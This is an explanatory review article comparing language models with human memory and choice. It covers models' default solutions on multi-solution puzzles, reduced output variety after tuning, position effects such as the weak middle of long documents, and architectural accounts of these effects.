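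The models could still find the solutions they rarely gave. In the room example, the clue "Cal has room 2" leaves only one arrangement. On the puzzles with six solutions, three of the models gave some solutions in only 4% to 10% of their answers, but gave those same solutions 95% to 100% of the time when clues ruled out the rest. A clue makes a puzzle easier, so this doesn't prove that the models consider those solutions when they answer without one.

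To predict the default, Hou and Tang compared the answers with those of simple search procedures. One procedure takes people in alphabetical order and gives each the first available room, going back if it gets stuck, so it puts Ann in room 1, Ben in 2 and Cal in 3. Another starts with whoever has the fewest options, so it puts Ben in room 1, then Ann in 2 and Cal in 3. On new puzzles where the two procedures led to different solutions, all six models matched the second more often, by 26 to 45 points. Hou and Tang had fixed these predictions before they generated any answers.

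Reversing the list of rooms to 3, 2, 1 changes the result of the second search to Ben in 2, Ann in 3 and Cal in 1. When Hou and Tang made this kind of change in puzzles with arbitrary words as labels, the newly predicted solution gained 42 to 49 points in the three models they tested. Both versions used the same words, which is strong evidence that the shift was not caused by how common those words were in the training text.

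The search rule predicts only part of the behaviour. Hou and Tang fitted a combination of eight procedures to the answers of five models. The procedures accounted for 52% to 80% of the answers, and the rest looked like random choice. The relevant order also depends on the task. When the models had to schedule a meeting, five of the six favoured the earliest possible time, wherever it appeared in the text. Even when an answer matches a search, the model may not have carried out that search internally.

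### Do people take the first workable option too?

People who satisfice in surveys may take the first acceptable option, so the models' defaults look like a familiar human shortcut. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, make a direct comparison possible. They gave 100 puzzles with three to eight solutions to 104 people, and 100 times each to three leading models. They measured variety among the correct answers with normalised entropy. For a puzzle with k solutions that occur with probabilities p, this is

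H = −Σ p log p / log k

The normalized entropy of the answers is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all solutions are equally common. If there are four solutions but only two of them occur, each equally often, it is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

| Puzzles | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five kinds | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Small sudokus | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
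| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

These figures don't show that people search differently from the models. Each person may well have taken the first solution that worked, but 104 people can start in different parts of the board, while repeated runs of one model tend to start in the same place. However, running the same model repeatedly can't fully explain the models' lack of variety. The three models come from different companies, yet their answers were closer to each other (total variation distances of 0.32 to 0.38) than to people's (0.45 to 0.54). Telling the models to answer like a human participant didn't consistently bring their answers closer to people's.

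People and models shared some preferences. In mazes with several shortest routes, both favoured routes with fewer turns. In arithmetic puzzles where the task was to make 24 from four numbers, both favoured solutions that combined the numbers in two pairs.

Flipping a board left to right or top to bottom changed the models' answers a great deal and people's very little. Solving a related puzzle beforehand influenced people but hardly affected the models, although the models saw both puzzles together in one image. So even if people and models both stop at the first workable option, different things seem to determine which option they find first.

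### What instruction tuning does to variety

The loss of variety after tuning extends beyond numbers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that models with only pretraining also did better than tuned models at rock-paper-scissors, hide-and-seek and original writing. In some game situations, the tuned models became almost completely predictable, which an opponent can exploit. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

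A plausible reason is that the two kinds of training reward different things. If people write many different numbers after "a random number", a model predicts that text best by spreading its probability over them. In later training, an answer that raters like can earn full credit every time, and the model may get no extra reward for varying it. Repeating the same answer does no harm when a question has one right answer.

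Models can lose variety at different stages of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open family of models, through three versions of its later training. The reasoning versions lost more variety when they learned to imitate worked examples, while the ordinary assistant versions lost more when they learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The loss was in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, not in the format of written reasoning.

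Hou and Tang's results suggest that tuning can narrow what a model tends to say without removing its ability to say something else. An Olmo 3 reasoning model that had learned only from worked examples gave its default solution 64% of the time, but found the solution the clues required in 99.9% of cases. Hou and Tang did not test a version with only pretraining, so it is unknown whether tuning created these defaults or strengthened existing ones.

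### Shuffling the question

If the order of the options decides the default, changing the order for each request should produce more varied answers. Hou and Tang tested this by randomly relabelling the options and shuffling the facts, then translating the answers back. They measured the breadth of the valid answers as

breadth = 1 / (B Σ q²)

where B is the number of solutions and q is the share of answers that give each one. With four solutions, breadth is 25% if every answer is the same, 50% if two solutions are equally common and 100% if all four are.

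Shuffling raised breadth by 28 to 43 points on the main puzzles and by 13 to 31 points on logic puzzles in ordinary language. Asking the models to choose a solution at random changed breadth on the main puzzles by only −3 to +2 points, and a higher temperature added only 2 to 7 points. Asking for a random choice doesn't change the order, so a model can still arrive at the same solution first.

Shuffling has drawbacks. It makes answers harder to reproduce, and someone has to keep track of the new labels. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, also gave 4 points fewer valid answers on the logic puzzles. Shuffling fails when the order doesn't come from the text. Shuffling the details of a meeting request did not produce more varied times, because the earliest slot remained the earliest. Telling the models to try the times in a random order helped by 14 to 53 points, but four of the six models may have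 lost too many valid answers.

The shuffling works because ordinary software supplies the randomness, while the model's habits stay the same. For a random number, Ansari recommends using a random number generator and passing the result to the model.

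## Do models lose the middle of a document as people lose the middle of a list?

Schneier and Sanders' last comparison is between a model reading a long document and a person recalling a list. As with survey options, primacy is an advantage for the first items and recency is an advantage for the last. When both occur, accuracy is lowest in the middle, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. Some models show this curve for facts in a document, but their curve changes with length and content in ways that the human curve does not.

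### The curve in people

In 1962, the psychologist Bennet Murdock gave 103 students lists of 10 to 40 unrelated words, at one word every second or every two seconds. After each list, the students recalled as many words as they could in any order. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, the recency effect, which is better recall of the last words in a list, covered about the last eight words, even in the longest lists. The table shows recall at the start of the lists. Its last column gives average recall after the third word, where recall levels off, and leaves out the last 15 words to exclude the recency effect.

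| List | First word | Second word | Third word | Level stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, 2 seconds each | 55% | 42% | 37% | 31% |
| 20 words, 1 second each | 46% | 27% | 20% | 16% |
| 40 words, 1 second each | 30% | 20% | 13% | 12% |

The advantage of early words (primacy) had mostly disappeared by the fourth word. An extra second per word nearly doubled recall in the middle of the list, where recall was level. Doubling the length of the list lowered recall of each of the first three words.

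In 1966, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed that the two ends of the curve respond to different conditions. They gave soldiers lists of 15 words to recall, either at once or after counting aloud for 10 or 30 seconds. Thirty seconds of counting removed recency but hardly affected recall of the beginning or middle of the list. In a companion experiment, presenting the words more slowly improved recall of the beginning and middle but did little for the last few words. Rundus and Atkinson's *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall* (1969) cites an experiment by Postman and Phillips in which arithmetic before recall also removed recency and left primacy.

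A delay doesn't always remove the recency effect, though. In experiments reported in Glenberg's *A two-process account of long-term serial position effects*, people did distracting tasks between the items as well as before recall, and they still remembered the last items better.

Primacy also depends on the type of test. In *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, Poltrock and MacLeod (1977) put 15 seconds of distraction before and after every word. When tested immediately after the list, people showed primacy if they had to recall the words, but not in a recognition test, where they only had to identify words they had seen. In most tests of models, the model answers a question about one particular fact, which is closer to recognition than to free recall.

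A document also differs from a list of unrelated words because its sentences are connected. In the 1960s, M. Clark and G. Bower had people make up a story that included all the words on a list and picture the story in their minds. People who did this at their own pace learned ten words almost perfectly, so there was no weak middle to measure. They took about 6 to 12 seconds per word, far longer than Murdock's students had, and the extra time may explain part of the result. Still, the result suggests that connections between items can make people less likely to forget the middle. The list experiments are therefore an uncertain guide to what people forget from a report or a novel, which would be a closer comparison with a document given to a model.

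### From a U-shaped curve to a slope

The effect in models takes its name from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and several documents, and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. Models answered more accurately when this document was near the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. The inputs had at most about 6,000 tokens, and some researchers did not find the effect with inputs of about 100,000 tokens.

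Veseli, Chibane and colleagues explain this disagreement in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) by measuring input length as a share of each model's context window. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A short passage might state that John's kitchen has a marble floor and that Ethan is in John's kitchen. A lookup question would be whether the kitchen has a marble floor, and a reasoning question would be whether Ethan is in a room with one. The researchers placed the passage first, in the middle or last, and added irrelevant text until the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window.

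They measured the two halves of the curve separately:

primacy = accuracy when first − accuracy when in the middle

recency = accuracy when last − accuracy when in the middle

Suppose a model scores 90% with the passage first, 70% in the middle and 85% last. Primacy, the advantage of first place over the middle, is then 20 points, and recency, the advantage of last place over the middle, is 15, so the curve is U-shaped. If a longer input lowers the first score to 65% and leaves the others unchanged, primacy becomes −5. The curve now rises from start to end, and the middle is no longer the lowest point.

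All six models showed a similar pattern. The U-shaped curve was clearest when the input filled up to half of the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, but accuracy for passages at the end did not. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the relevant passage came last and worst when it came first.

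Much of the effect on reasoning came from failures to find the facts. Models answered the reasoning question correctly 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, when they got the matching lookup question right, and 35% to 52% of the time when they got it wrong. Guessing would have given 50%, because half of the statements were true. The position of the passage also mattered much less when the model got the lookup question right.

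Longer lists also shift where people begin recall towards the end. In experiments with lists of up to 15 words, people tended to start with the first word when the list was short, but more often with one of the last four words when it was long. However, Murdock's students still showed clear primacy with 40 words, recalling the first word 30% of the time and words in the level stretch 12% of the time. The effect therefore runs in the same direction in models and people only for some inputs, and different factors seem to alter it. Length can remove the beginning's advantage in models, while distraction after the list can remove the end's advantage in people.

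The comparison is indirect because no human list length corresponds exactly to a full context window. A fairer test would copy Glanzer and Cunitz by putting a counting task between the document and the question. If models resembled people, the last facts in the document would lose their advantage and the first facts would keep theirs.

### Where the middle is weak and where it is strong

Studies cited in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) show that the shape of the curve also depends on the model and the task. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found opposite curves within one benchmark, which tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. Accuracy was lowest in the middle when the models answered factual questions or wrote a missing paragraph,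 but most models did best in the middle when they had to choose the sentence that belonged in a gap.

On average, the models chose the right sentence only 21% of the time. Li and colleagues found that they relied on superficial clues, such as a repeated country name or a connecting word like "however". These clues work better in the middle of a report, where sentences tend to state concrete facts, than near the beginning and end, where sentences often summarise or introduce and are easier to confuse with each other. The models' better results in the middle therefore don't mean that they understood it better.

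The positions in this benchmark came from real reports, so the content changed along with the position. The same problem affects comparisons of the beginning and middle in any natural document. To measure the effect of position alone, an experimenter has to place the same fact at different points in the text.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues changed only the position of the instructions and answer options for the gap task, moving them from the end of the report to an earlier point. Accuracy improved for gaps near the instructions and fell for gaps further away. A fact's distance from the question may therefore matter as much as its place in the document. In Murdock's experiment, by contrast, everyone knew the task before the list began.

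Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* that none of 11 popular long-context benchmarks controlled position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks. They therefore built a test that put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of solved problems, unanswered problems or ordinary prose. Nine models each answered 50 problems under each condition. The table gives accuracy for eight of the models.

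| Model | Solved problems, about 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | 90% | 64% |
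| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |

Of the four newer models (MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1), three did about as well with the target in the middle as at the end when the problems around it were solved. All four still had large losses when the surrounding problems were unanswered. Ordinary prose had little effect on most of the five older models, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 30 points with 64,000 tokens of it.

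The surroundings may have mattered because the models sometimes gave the answer to one of the surrounding problems instead. Among the five older models, 76% of the errors in the middle matched the correct answer to one of those problems, compared with 22% of the errors at the end. Some matches would occur by chance because many answers were small whole numbers, but chance would probably not produce such a difference.

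These results don't establish a U-shaped curve, because Zhang and colleagues never put the target problem at the beginning. The losses with unanswered problems may not be failures to find the target. Someone who receives a hundred unanswered problems and solves the last one may have misunderstood which one to solve, rather than forgotten the one in the middle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate a position effect from this kind of distraction.

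Developers' own reports don't supply the missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables that four companies published with recent models and found none of the seven families of long-context tests they were looking for. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that the developers of Kimi K3, which has a million-token context window, reported benchmark scores but not how well the model recalls facts from different positions. A model can score well on a long-context benchmark and still recall the middle poorly if few of the questions depend on facts there.

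### The second-to-last letter

Models that make good use of text near the end can still be poor at finding an item by its position from the end. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, gave models short lists of letters or words and asked, for example, for the third item from the beginning or the second from the end. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list wrong 27% of the time. When asked for the second-to-last line of a two-line piece of code, which is the first line, it was wrong most of the time.

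Qwen3.5-9B always gave the right length for lists of up to 20 items. But when it had to name the item at a given place in a 20-item list, it was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the beginning and 16.1% when counting from the end. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were also worse at counting backwards. All three models answered without written reasoning. With reasoning, a larger Qwen model improved from 63% to 94% on a mixture of forward and backward questions, but it still often got the backward ones wrong.

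This task differs from the usual test of a weak middle, in which a model can find, say, the colour of Anna's car by matching the words "Anna" and "car" in a document. Matching words doesn't help it find the second-to-last letter, because nothing in the letter itself resembles the question. Recency in document search therefore predicts little about how well a model finds that letter.

The result also makes forgetting a poor description of the error, since a person who can see four letters can point to the third without having to remember them. *The Position Curse* includes no human participants, but it would be surprising if literate adults with the list in front of them failed a quarter of the time. It would be less surprising if people failed that often when asked for the second-to-last word of a long list they had only heard.

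### Length or competition?

If models make mistakes on long documents mainly because the documents contain text that resembles the answer, length by itself should cause few mistakes. Yinuo Liu (2026) tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random position and ended by asking for the code. The rest of the prompt was either neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, or more statements in the same form with other codes.

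With neutral filler, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 for prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements at the same lengths, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Because the target's position was random, accuracy with neutral filler is unlikely to have been much lower in the middle of the prompt. Even if it were perfect in the first and last thirds, an average of 0.96 would require an accuracy of 0.88 in the middle third.

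Most of the loss in accuracy came from rival statements that gave the river a different code. Statements about the code of a mountain or a garden had little effect. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models had an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 when there were no rival statements and 0.25 to 0.52 when there was at least one.

Liu measured the harm by comparing the probability of the right code in a short prompt with its probability in the longer one:

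loss = ln(p_short / p_long)

For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 without a rival, 1.37 with one and 3.45 with six or more. A loss of 1.37 means the right code kept about a quarter of its original probability (e^−1.37 ≈ 0.25), and 3.45 means it kept about 3%.

Part of this loss was unavoidable because the prompts contained contradictions. If a prompt gives two codes for the river and nothing indicates which is correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. Giving each code half of the probability would produce a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The model's loss was about twice that, so it did worse than a perfect guesser. Prompts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 rivals on average, and no reader could have answered those reliably.

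The comparison with neutral filler doesn't have this problem, and it shows that thousands of extra tokens can be almost harmless. But the models had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and only one received 32,000 tokens of neutral text. The task was also unusually easy, because the question repeated the wording of the target. Veseli and colleagues found position effects even with irrelevant text around the target, perhaps partly because some of their questions required combining facts. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival, so the experiment can't show whether statements about mountains and gardens remain harmless at that length.

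### Interference in people and models

Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material disrupts memory for later material, as when someone types an old password after changing it. In 1962, Keppel and Underwood found that people became worse at a short-term memory task over its first few trials. People who learn several lists sometimes recall words from an earlier list when asked for the latest one. The models that gave the answer to a neighbouring mathematics problem made a similar mistake.

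Rival codes for the river are only a loose match for proactive interference, because the rivals could come before or after the target, and no code was more up to date than another. A closer match would give the river a series of codes and ask for the latest, so that only one answer is right. Liu cites a study that tested models this way, in which accuracy fell towards zero roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same amount. For example, if going from 4 earlier codes to 8 lowered accuracy by ten points, going from 32 to 64 would too (the figures are invented).

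In people, proactive interference in short-term memory seems to peak quickly. Murdock linked the end of the primacy effect after three or four words to findings that this interference was greatest after about three earlier words. If that is right, earlier items interfere with memory for later ones in both people and models, but the effect levels off in people while models keep getting worse. The tasks were very different, though, and a person who heard 64 successive codes for the same river might also do badly.

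Interference is still a better basis for comparison than the U-shaped curve, because similarity between items matters for both people and models. The same advice also applies to both, which is to remove outdated versions. Deleting old prices from a file should help a new employee and a model, even if they confuse the prices for different reasons.

### Remembering a text and searching it

In all of these experiments on models, the text was still in the context when the model answered, whereas Murdock's students no longer had the list. A sentence that a model overlooks is therefore still available for its computation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues demonstrated this by leaving the mathematics problem in the middle and adding a copy at the end, which contained no new information. With 8,000 tokens of text, accuracy in all nine models returned to within four points of its normal level for a problem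 placed at the end.

The remedy worked less well with longer text. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested this way still scored 10 and 12 points below their usual score for the end position. Repeating the problem only in the middle helped some models a great deal and others not at all.

There is no obvious reason for the errors of a person searching an open document to form a U-shaped curve, although such a person seems at first to be a better comparison. The reader may skim past a clause, or stop at the first price and miss a later correction. But a reader who starts at the top and tires would miss more towards the end, and one who uses a search function would find an exact phrase equally well on any page. Position might affect how long the search takes more than whether it succeeds.

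A model that answers immediately doesn't search like this either, because it can't turn back a page and reread it with the question in mind. When the question comes after the document, the model has already processed the document without it, since attention only combines information from earlier tokens. The model is more like someone who takes detailed notes on a report before learning the question, then gets one quick look at the notes. On this view, the task lies between remembering and searching.

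Writing out its reasoning makes a model more like a person searching a text. Veseli and colleagues mention substantial gains from methods in which a model writes out the relevant facts before answering. The facts are then at the end of the context, close to the answer, much as a reader might copy a sentence from page 40 onto a notepad. The gains may also come from splitting a hard task into easier steps.

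Researchers could compare people and models directly by giving both the same long report and moving the same facts between the beginning, middle and end. Some people would read it once and answer without it, while others would keep it but have a time limit. Half of each group would see the question before reading and half afterwards. The comparison with memory would deserve more weight if models' errors resembled those of the people without the report, while hurried reading would be the better comparison if they resembled those of the people who kept it.

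## What causes the weak middle in models and in human memory?

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers, each with its own attention step. This design favours the beginning and end of a text even before training. Training can add to the effect if some parts of a text matter more than others for the task. Only some of psychologists' explanations for the human curve have a counterpart in models.

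### Why influence collects at the beginning

Attention at each position can use only the token there and earlier ones, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it in advance. Engineers call this restriction causal masking.

Causal masking gives early tokens an advantage that grows with every layer. After one layer, the second position holds a mixture of the first two tokens, so when the last position attends to that position in the next layer, it also receives some of the first token. The first token can reach the last position directly or through any position in between. The last token has no indirect routes because earlier positions cannot attend to it.

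Suppose that a text has four tokens, that the network has two layers, and that attention is uniform, so each position takes an equal average of everything it can draw on. After the first layer, position 1 contains only token 1. Token 1 also makes up half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. The second layer averages these four mixtures at position 4, where the share of token 1 becomes

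1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 0.52

Token 4 appears in only one of the four mixtures and makes up a quarter of it, so its share is 1/4 × 1/4 ≈ 0.06.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so a layer revises the content of a position instead of replacing it. If half of the signal at each position comes from attention and the other half passes through unchanged, the four tokens have quite different shares at the last position.

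| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half passed straight through | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The last row is a lopsided U. Of the last token's 0.39, 0.25 bypasses attention in both layers (1/2 × 1/2).

### A formula for untrained networks

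Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, a paper from March 2026, extended this calculation to long texts and any number of layers. Let x be a token's position as a share of the text's length and H the number of layers. With causal masking alone, the influence on the last position is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

on a scale where the average over the whole text is 1. With one layer, the formula gives 1 everywhere. With two, it gives 4.6 at a point 1% of the way through the text, 0.7 halfway through and 0.1 at the 90% mark. Half of the total influence then comes from the first 19% of the text. With three layers, half comes from the first 7%, and with four from the first 2.5%. Residual connections add a spike on the last token.

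Attention in an untrained network is roughly uniform because the weights are random and no token is a better match for another than the rest. To test the formula, Chowdhury gave random weights to a 24-layer network, Qwen2-0.5B, and measured how much a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens altered the output at the last position. The predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the network's positional encoding, which supplies information about token order, made almost no difference. Untrained versions of GPT-2 showed the same U-shape.

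These networks had processed no human writing, so this part of the weak middle can't be an imitation of people. It also remained after training. In the Qwen2 network, the most influential position had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times as much after full training. Chowdhury suggests that training doesn't remove the imbalance because the signal that adjusts the network is also weakest for the middle positions, so the network learns to use them more slowly.

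### What the architecture leaves unexplained

This kind of influence doesn't measure how well a model retrieves facts, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that it does. A token with little influence on average can still decide the answer when the question is about it, because trained attention is far from uniform. In the experiment with secret codes, a small model found a single code among 32,000 tokens of neutral filler almost every time.

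The predicted recency also has the wrong shape. It is a spike on one token, and in most prompts the last token belongs to the question or to a formatting marker rather than to the last document. The part of the spike that bypasses attention in every layer has a weight of

(1 − α)^H

where α is the share of the signal that each layer takes from attention. With α = 0.5, this weight is 0.25 for two layers and less than one ten-millionth for 24. Even with α = 0.1, it is only 0.08 for 24 layers. In the trained Qwen2 network, the extra influence extended over the last 10% to 15% of the text, which Chowdhury attributes to learning. The kind of recency that could help a model with the last facts in a document therefore seems to come from training.

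Earlier theory had the opposite problem of predicting no recency at all. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network with masked attention and no residual connections, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. They also showed that positional encodings can work against this, because many of them make attention weaker with distance. If the weight falls by a factor of e^−m with each token of distance and the network has t layers, the most influential token is about

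t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back. With m = 0.1, this is about 114 tokens for 12 layers and 228 for 24. Extra layers shift influence towards the beginning of the text, while a steeper decline shifts it towards the end.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined masking, residual connections and positional encodings. They measured α in every layer of ten trained models instead of assuming one value. They then predicted each token's influence and compared the predictions with measurements for 30 combinations of model and text collection. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move, as a share of the text's length, for the predicted pattern to match the measured one. This error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with α fixed at 0.5, and 0.09 with the measured values. They also changed the strength of attention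 in six models, and the influence of the text's two ends shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

Each theory has a weakness that the other avoids. Chowdhury objects that measurements from trained networks can't separate the effects of the architecture from those of training. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that with the same α in every layer, Chowdhury's model also gives the first token all the influence once the network is deep enough. Their theory fits trained models much better, but their main comparison used texts of only 256 tokens, and they leave the question of how influence affects retrieval for future work.

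Together, the two theories suggest that the architecture creates a bias and that training determines its final shape. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, conclude that neither causal masking nor residual connections alone make a U-shape inevitable. They prove that both ends have an advantage under certain conditions, which a particular network may or may not meet.

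### Learning which parts of a text matter

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled items followed by one more item, which matched at least one of the eight. The networks had to find its label. When the match was equally likely to be in any place, the networks favoured the beginning, more strongly with more layers, but showed no U-shape. When the researchers made the first or the last of the eight items the match in every training sequence, a U-shape appeared, but only in networks with positional encodings. None of the other arrangements they tried produced one.

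Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle* (not the 2023 paper that named the effect), tested whether training on two classic memory tasks could produce the curve. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to return the whole list in any order. In the running span task, it had to return the last one to seven words, with a cue giving the number.

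| Training task | Result |
|---|---|
| Free recall | Almost perfect recall, starting with the first words |
| Running span | Better recall of words nearer the end |
| Both together | U-shaped accuracy in both GPT-2 models; almost perfect recall in Llama, which started from both ends |

With free recall alone, primacy therefore appeared in the order of the answers but not in their accuracy. It affected accuracy only when the GPT-2 models had to learn both tasks.

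The recency arises because the running span task gave the models more practice on the last few words. Every cue covers the last word, but only one in seven covers the seventh word from the end. The primacy is more surprising, because free recall needs every word equally. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that it came from processing the list in one direction. To check, they trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, an older design that also takes in words one at a time, showed strong primacy. T5, which can use later words as well as earlier ones while it encodes the list, showed none. This supports their explanation, but T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, so the result doesn't isolate causal masking as the cause.

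The same pattern appeared when the models had to fill in missing symbols from a sequence, a task closer to ordinary pretraining. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the weak middle is an adaptation to what the training tasks require, not a sign of lost information. Their experiment shows that such requirements can produce this pattern, but they did not measure whether predicting ordinary text has the same requirements. It may well have them, since a pronoun usually refers to something recent, while a title or an opening instruction can matter throughout a text.

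### Attention sinks

In many trained transformers, some attention heads put most of their attention weight on the first token or the first few, even if these tokens carry little meaning. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to 1, so when no other token is relevant, the weight goes to these tokens.

Wu and colleagues link attention sinks to causal masking, because the first token is the only one that every position can draw on. Their theory also covers a mask that lets every position draw on a group of opening tokens. Under that mask, influence converges on the group rather than the first token alone, and earlier experiments had found sinks on every token in such a group.

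To find out what the sinks do, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers that contained them. Accuracy in free recall fell across the whole list, most of all for the first word. Performance on the running span task did not change significantly. In the models trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 versions lost their U-shape completely, while Llama got worse only near the beginning.

Disrupting a whole layer also interferes with anything else that layer does, so the drop in accuracy might have had little to do with the sinks. A further test makes this less likely, because when the researchers disrupted attention to other positions, recall suffered only around those positions. The sinks therefore seem to help these models use the whole list, especially its beginning.

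### The same curve without attention

Mamba is a language model that doesn't use attention. It keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with every token, much as a person might keep revising one page of notes. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave two such models lists of 8 to 128 statements like "Mike likes Sara" and then asked them to complete one of the statements. Accuracy was again highest for statements at the start and end of the list.

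The state consists of many channels, and old content fades from them at different rates. If a channel keeps 90% of its content at each step, only about 0.5% is left after 50 tokens. If it keeps 99.9%, about 95% is left. Channels that fade fast therefore favour recent statements. Airlangga and colleagues traced primacy to a small set of channels that hardly fade. Blocking the first statement from these channels sharply reduced recall of it, while blocking it from an equal number of random channels had little effect. Mamba normally starts with an empty state, and filling one layer's initial state with random values improved recall of the middle.

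They also put random tokens between the list and the question, much like the counting task Glanzer and Cunitz gave people. Accuracy fell for every part of the list, most of all for the recent statements. In people, counting harmed recall of only the last words, so the match is close for recent items but poor for the rest of the list.

### Explanations of the curve in people

In the classic explanation, people remember the two ends of a list well for different reasons. The last words are still in a short-term store when recall begins, unless counting aloud has pushed them out. The first words are remembered because people repeat them to themselves while the list continues. *Specialized recall procedures* (Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana, 2026) reviews experiments in which people said aloud whatever came to mind as they studied a list. They repeated the early words most, and the more often they repeated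 a word, the more likely they were to recall it later.

Rehearsal also makes early words more recent. When Brodie and Murdock plotted recall against when each word was last rehearsed, instead of its place in the list, primacy disappeared and a nearly continuous recency effect remained. *Rehearsal development as development of iterative recall processes* predicts that, if this is right, primacy should grow as children learn to include early words in later rehearsals, while their recall of the last words should stay the same. But Lohnas and colleagues also describe an objection from Donald Laming, who argues that rehearsing a word is itself a small act of recall. If so, rehearsal can't explain recall until someone explains why people rehearse the words they do.

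The short-term store has a problem of its own, because recency survives when people do distracting tasks after every word. *Distinctiveness* offers an explanation. A memory is easier to pick out if it stands apart from its neighbours in time, as the nearest telephone pole in a long row stands out from the others. What matters is the ratio between the ages of neighbouring memories:

- If words come one second apart and recall starts one second after the last, the last two words are 1 and 2 seconds old. The ratio is 2.
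- After another 30 seconds of counting, they are 31 and 32 seconds old. The ratio is about 1.03, and the last word no longer stands out.
- With 15 seconds of distraction after every word, they are about 15 and 30 seconds old, so the ratio is 2 again.

The first word also stands out, because it has a neighbour on only one side.

In another account, a person's mental context drifts slowly as the list goes on. People link each word to their context at that moment and later use their current context as a cue. When recall begins, this context is most like that of the last words, which produces recency. *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* attributes primacy mainly to stronger links between the early words and their contexts. Recalling a word also brings back its old context, which explains why people tend to recall neighbouring words together.

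Drifting context has the closest formal counterpart in machine learning. Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory*, compared a leading model of this kind with a recurrent translation network that uses attention. Both compare the current state with every stored state and give stored state i the weight

exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

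where sᵢ is its similarity to the current state. They then retrieve the weighted average of the stored states. In the memory model, this holds on average over many recalls, because a person recalls one word at a time. When Salvatore and Zhang fitted both to data from 171 people, the network matched the recall curves more closely, although the memory model predicted better when there was little data. The translation network is a forerunner of the transformer, so the match doesn't automatically extend to current language models.

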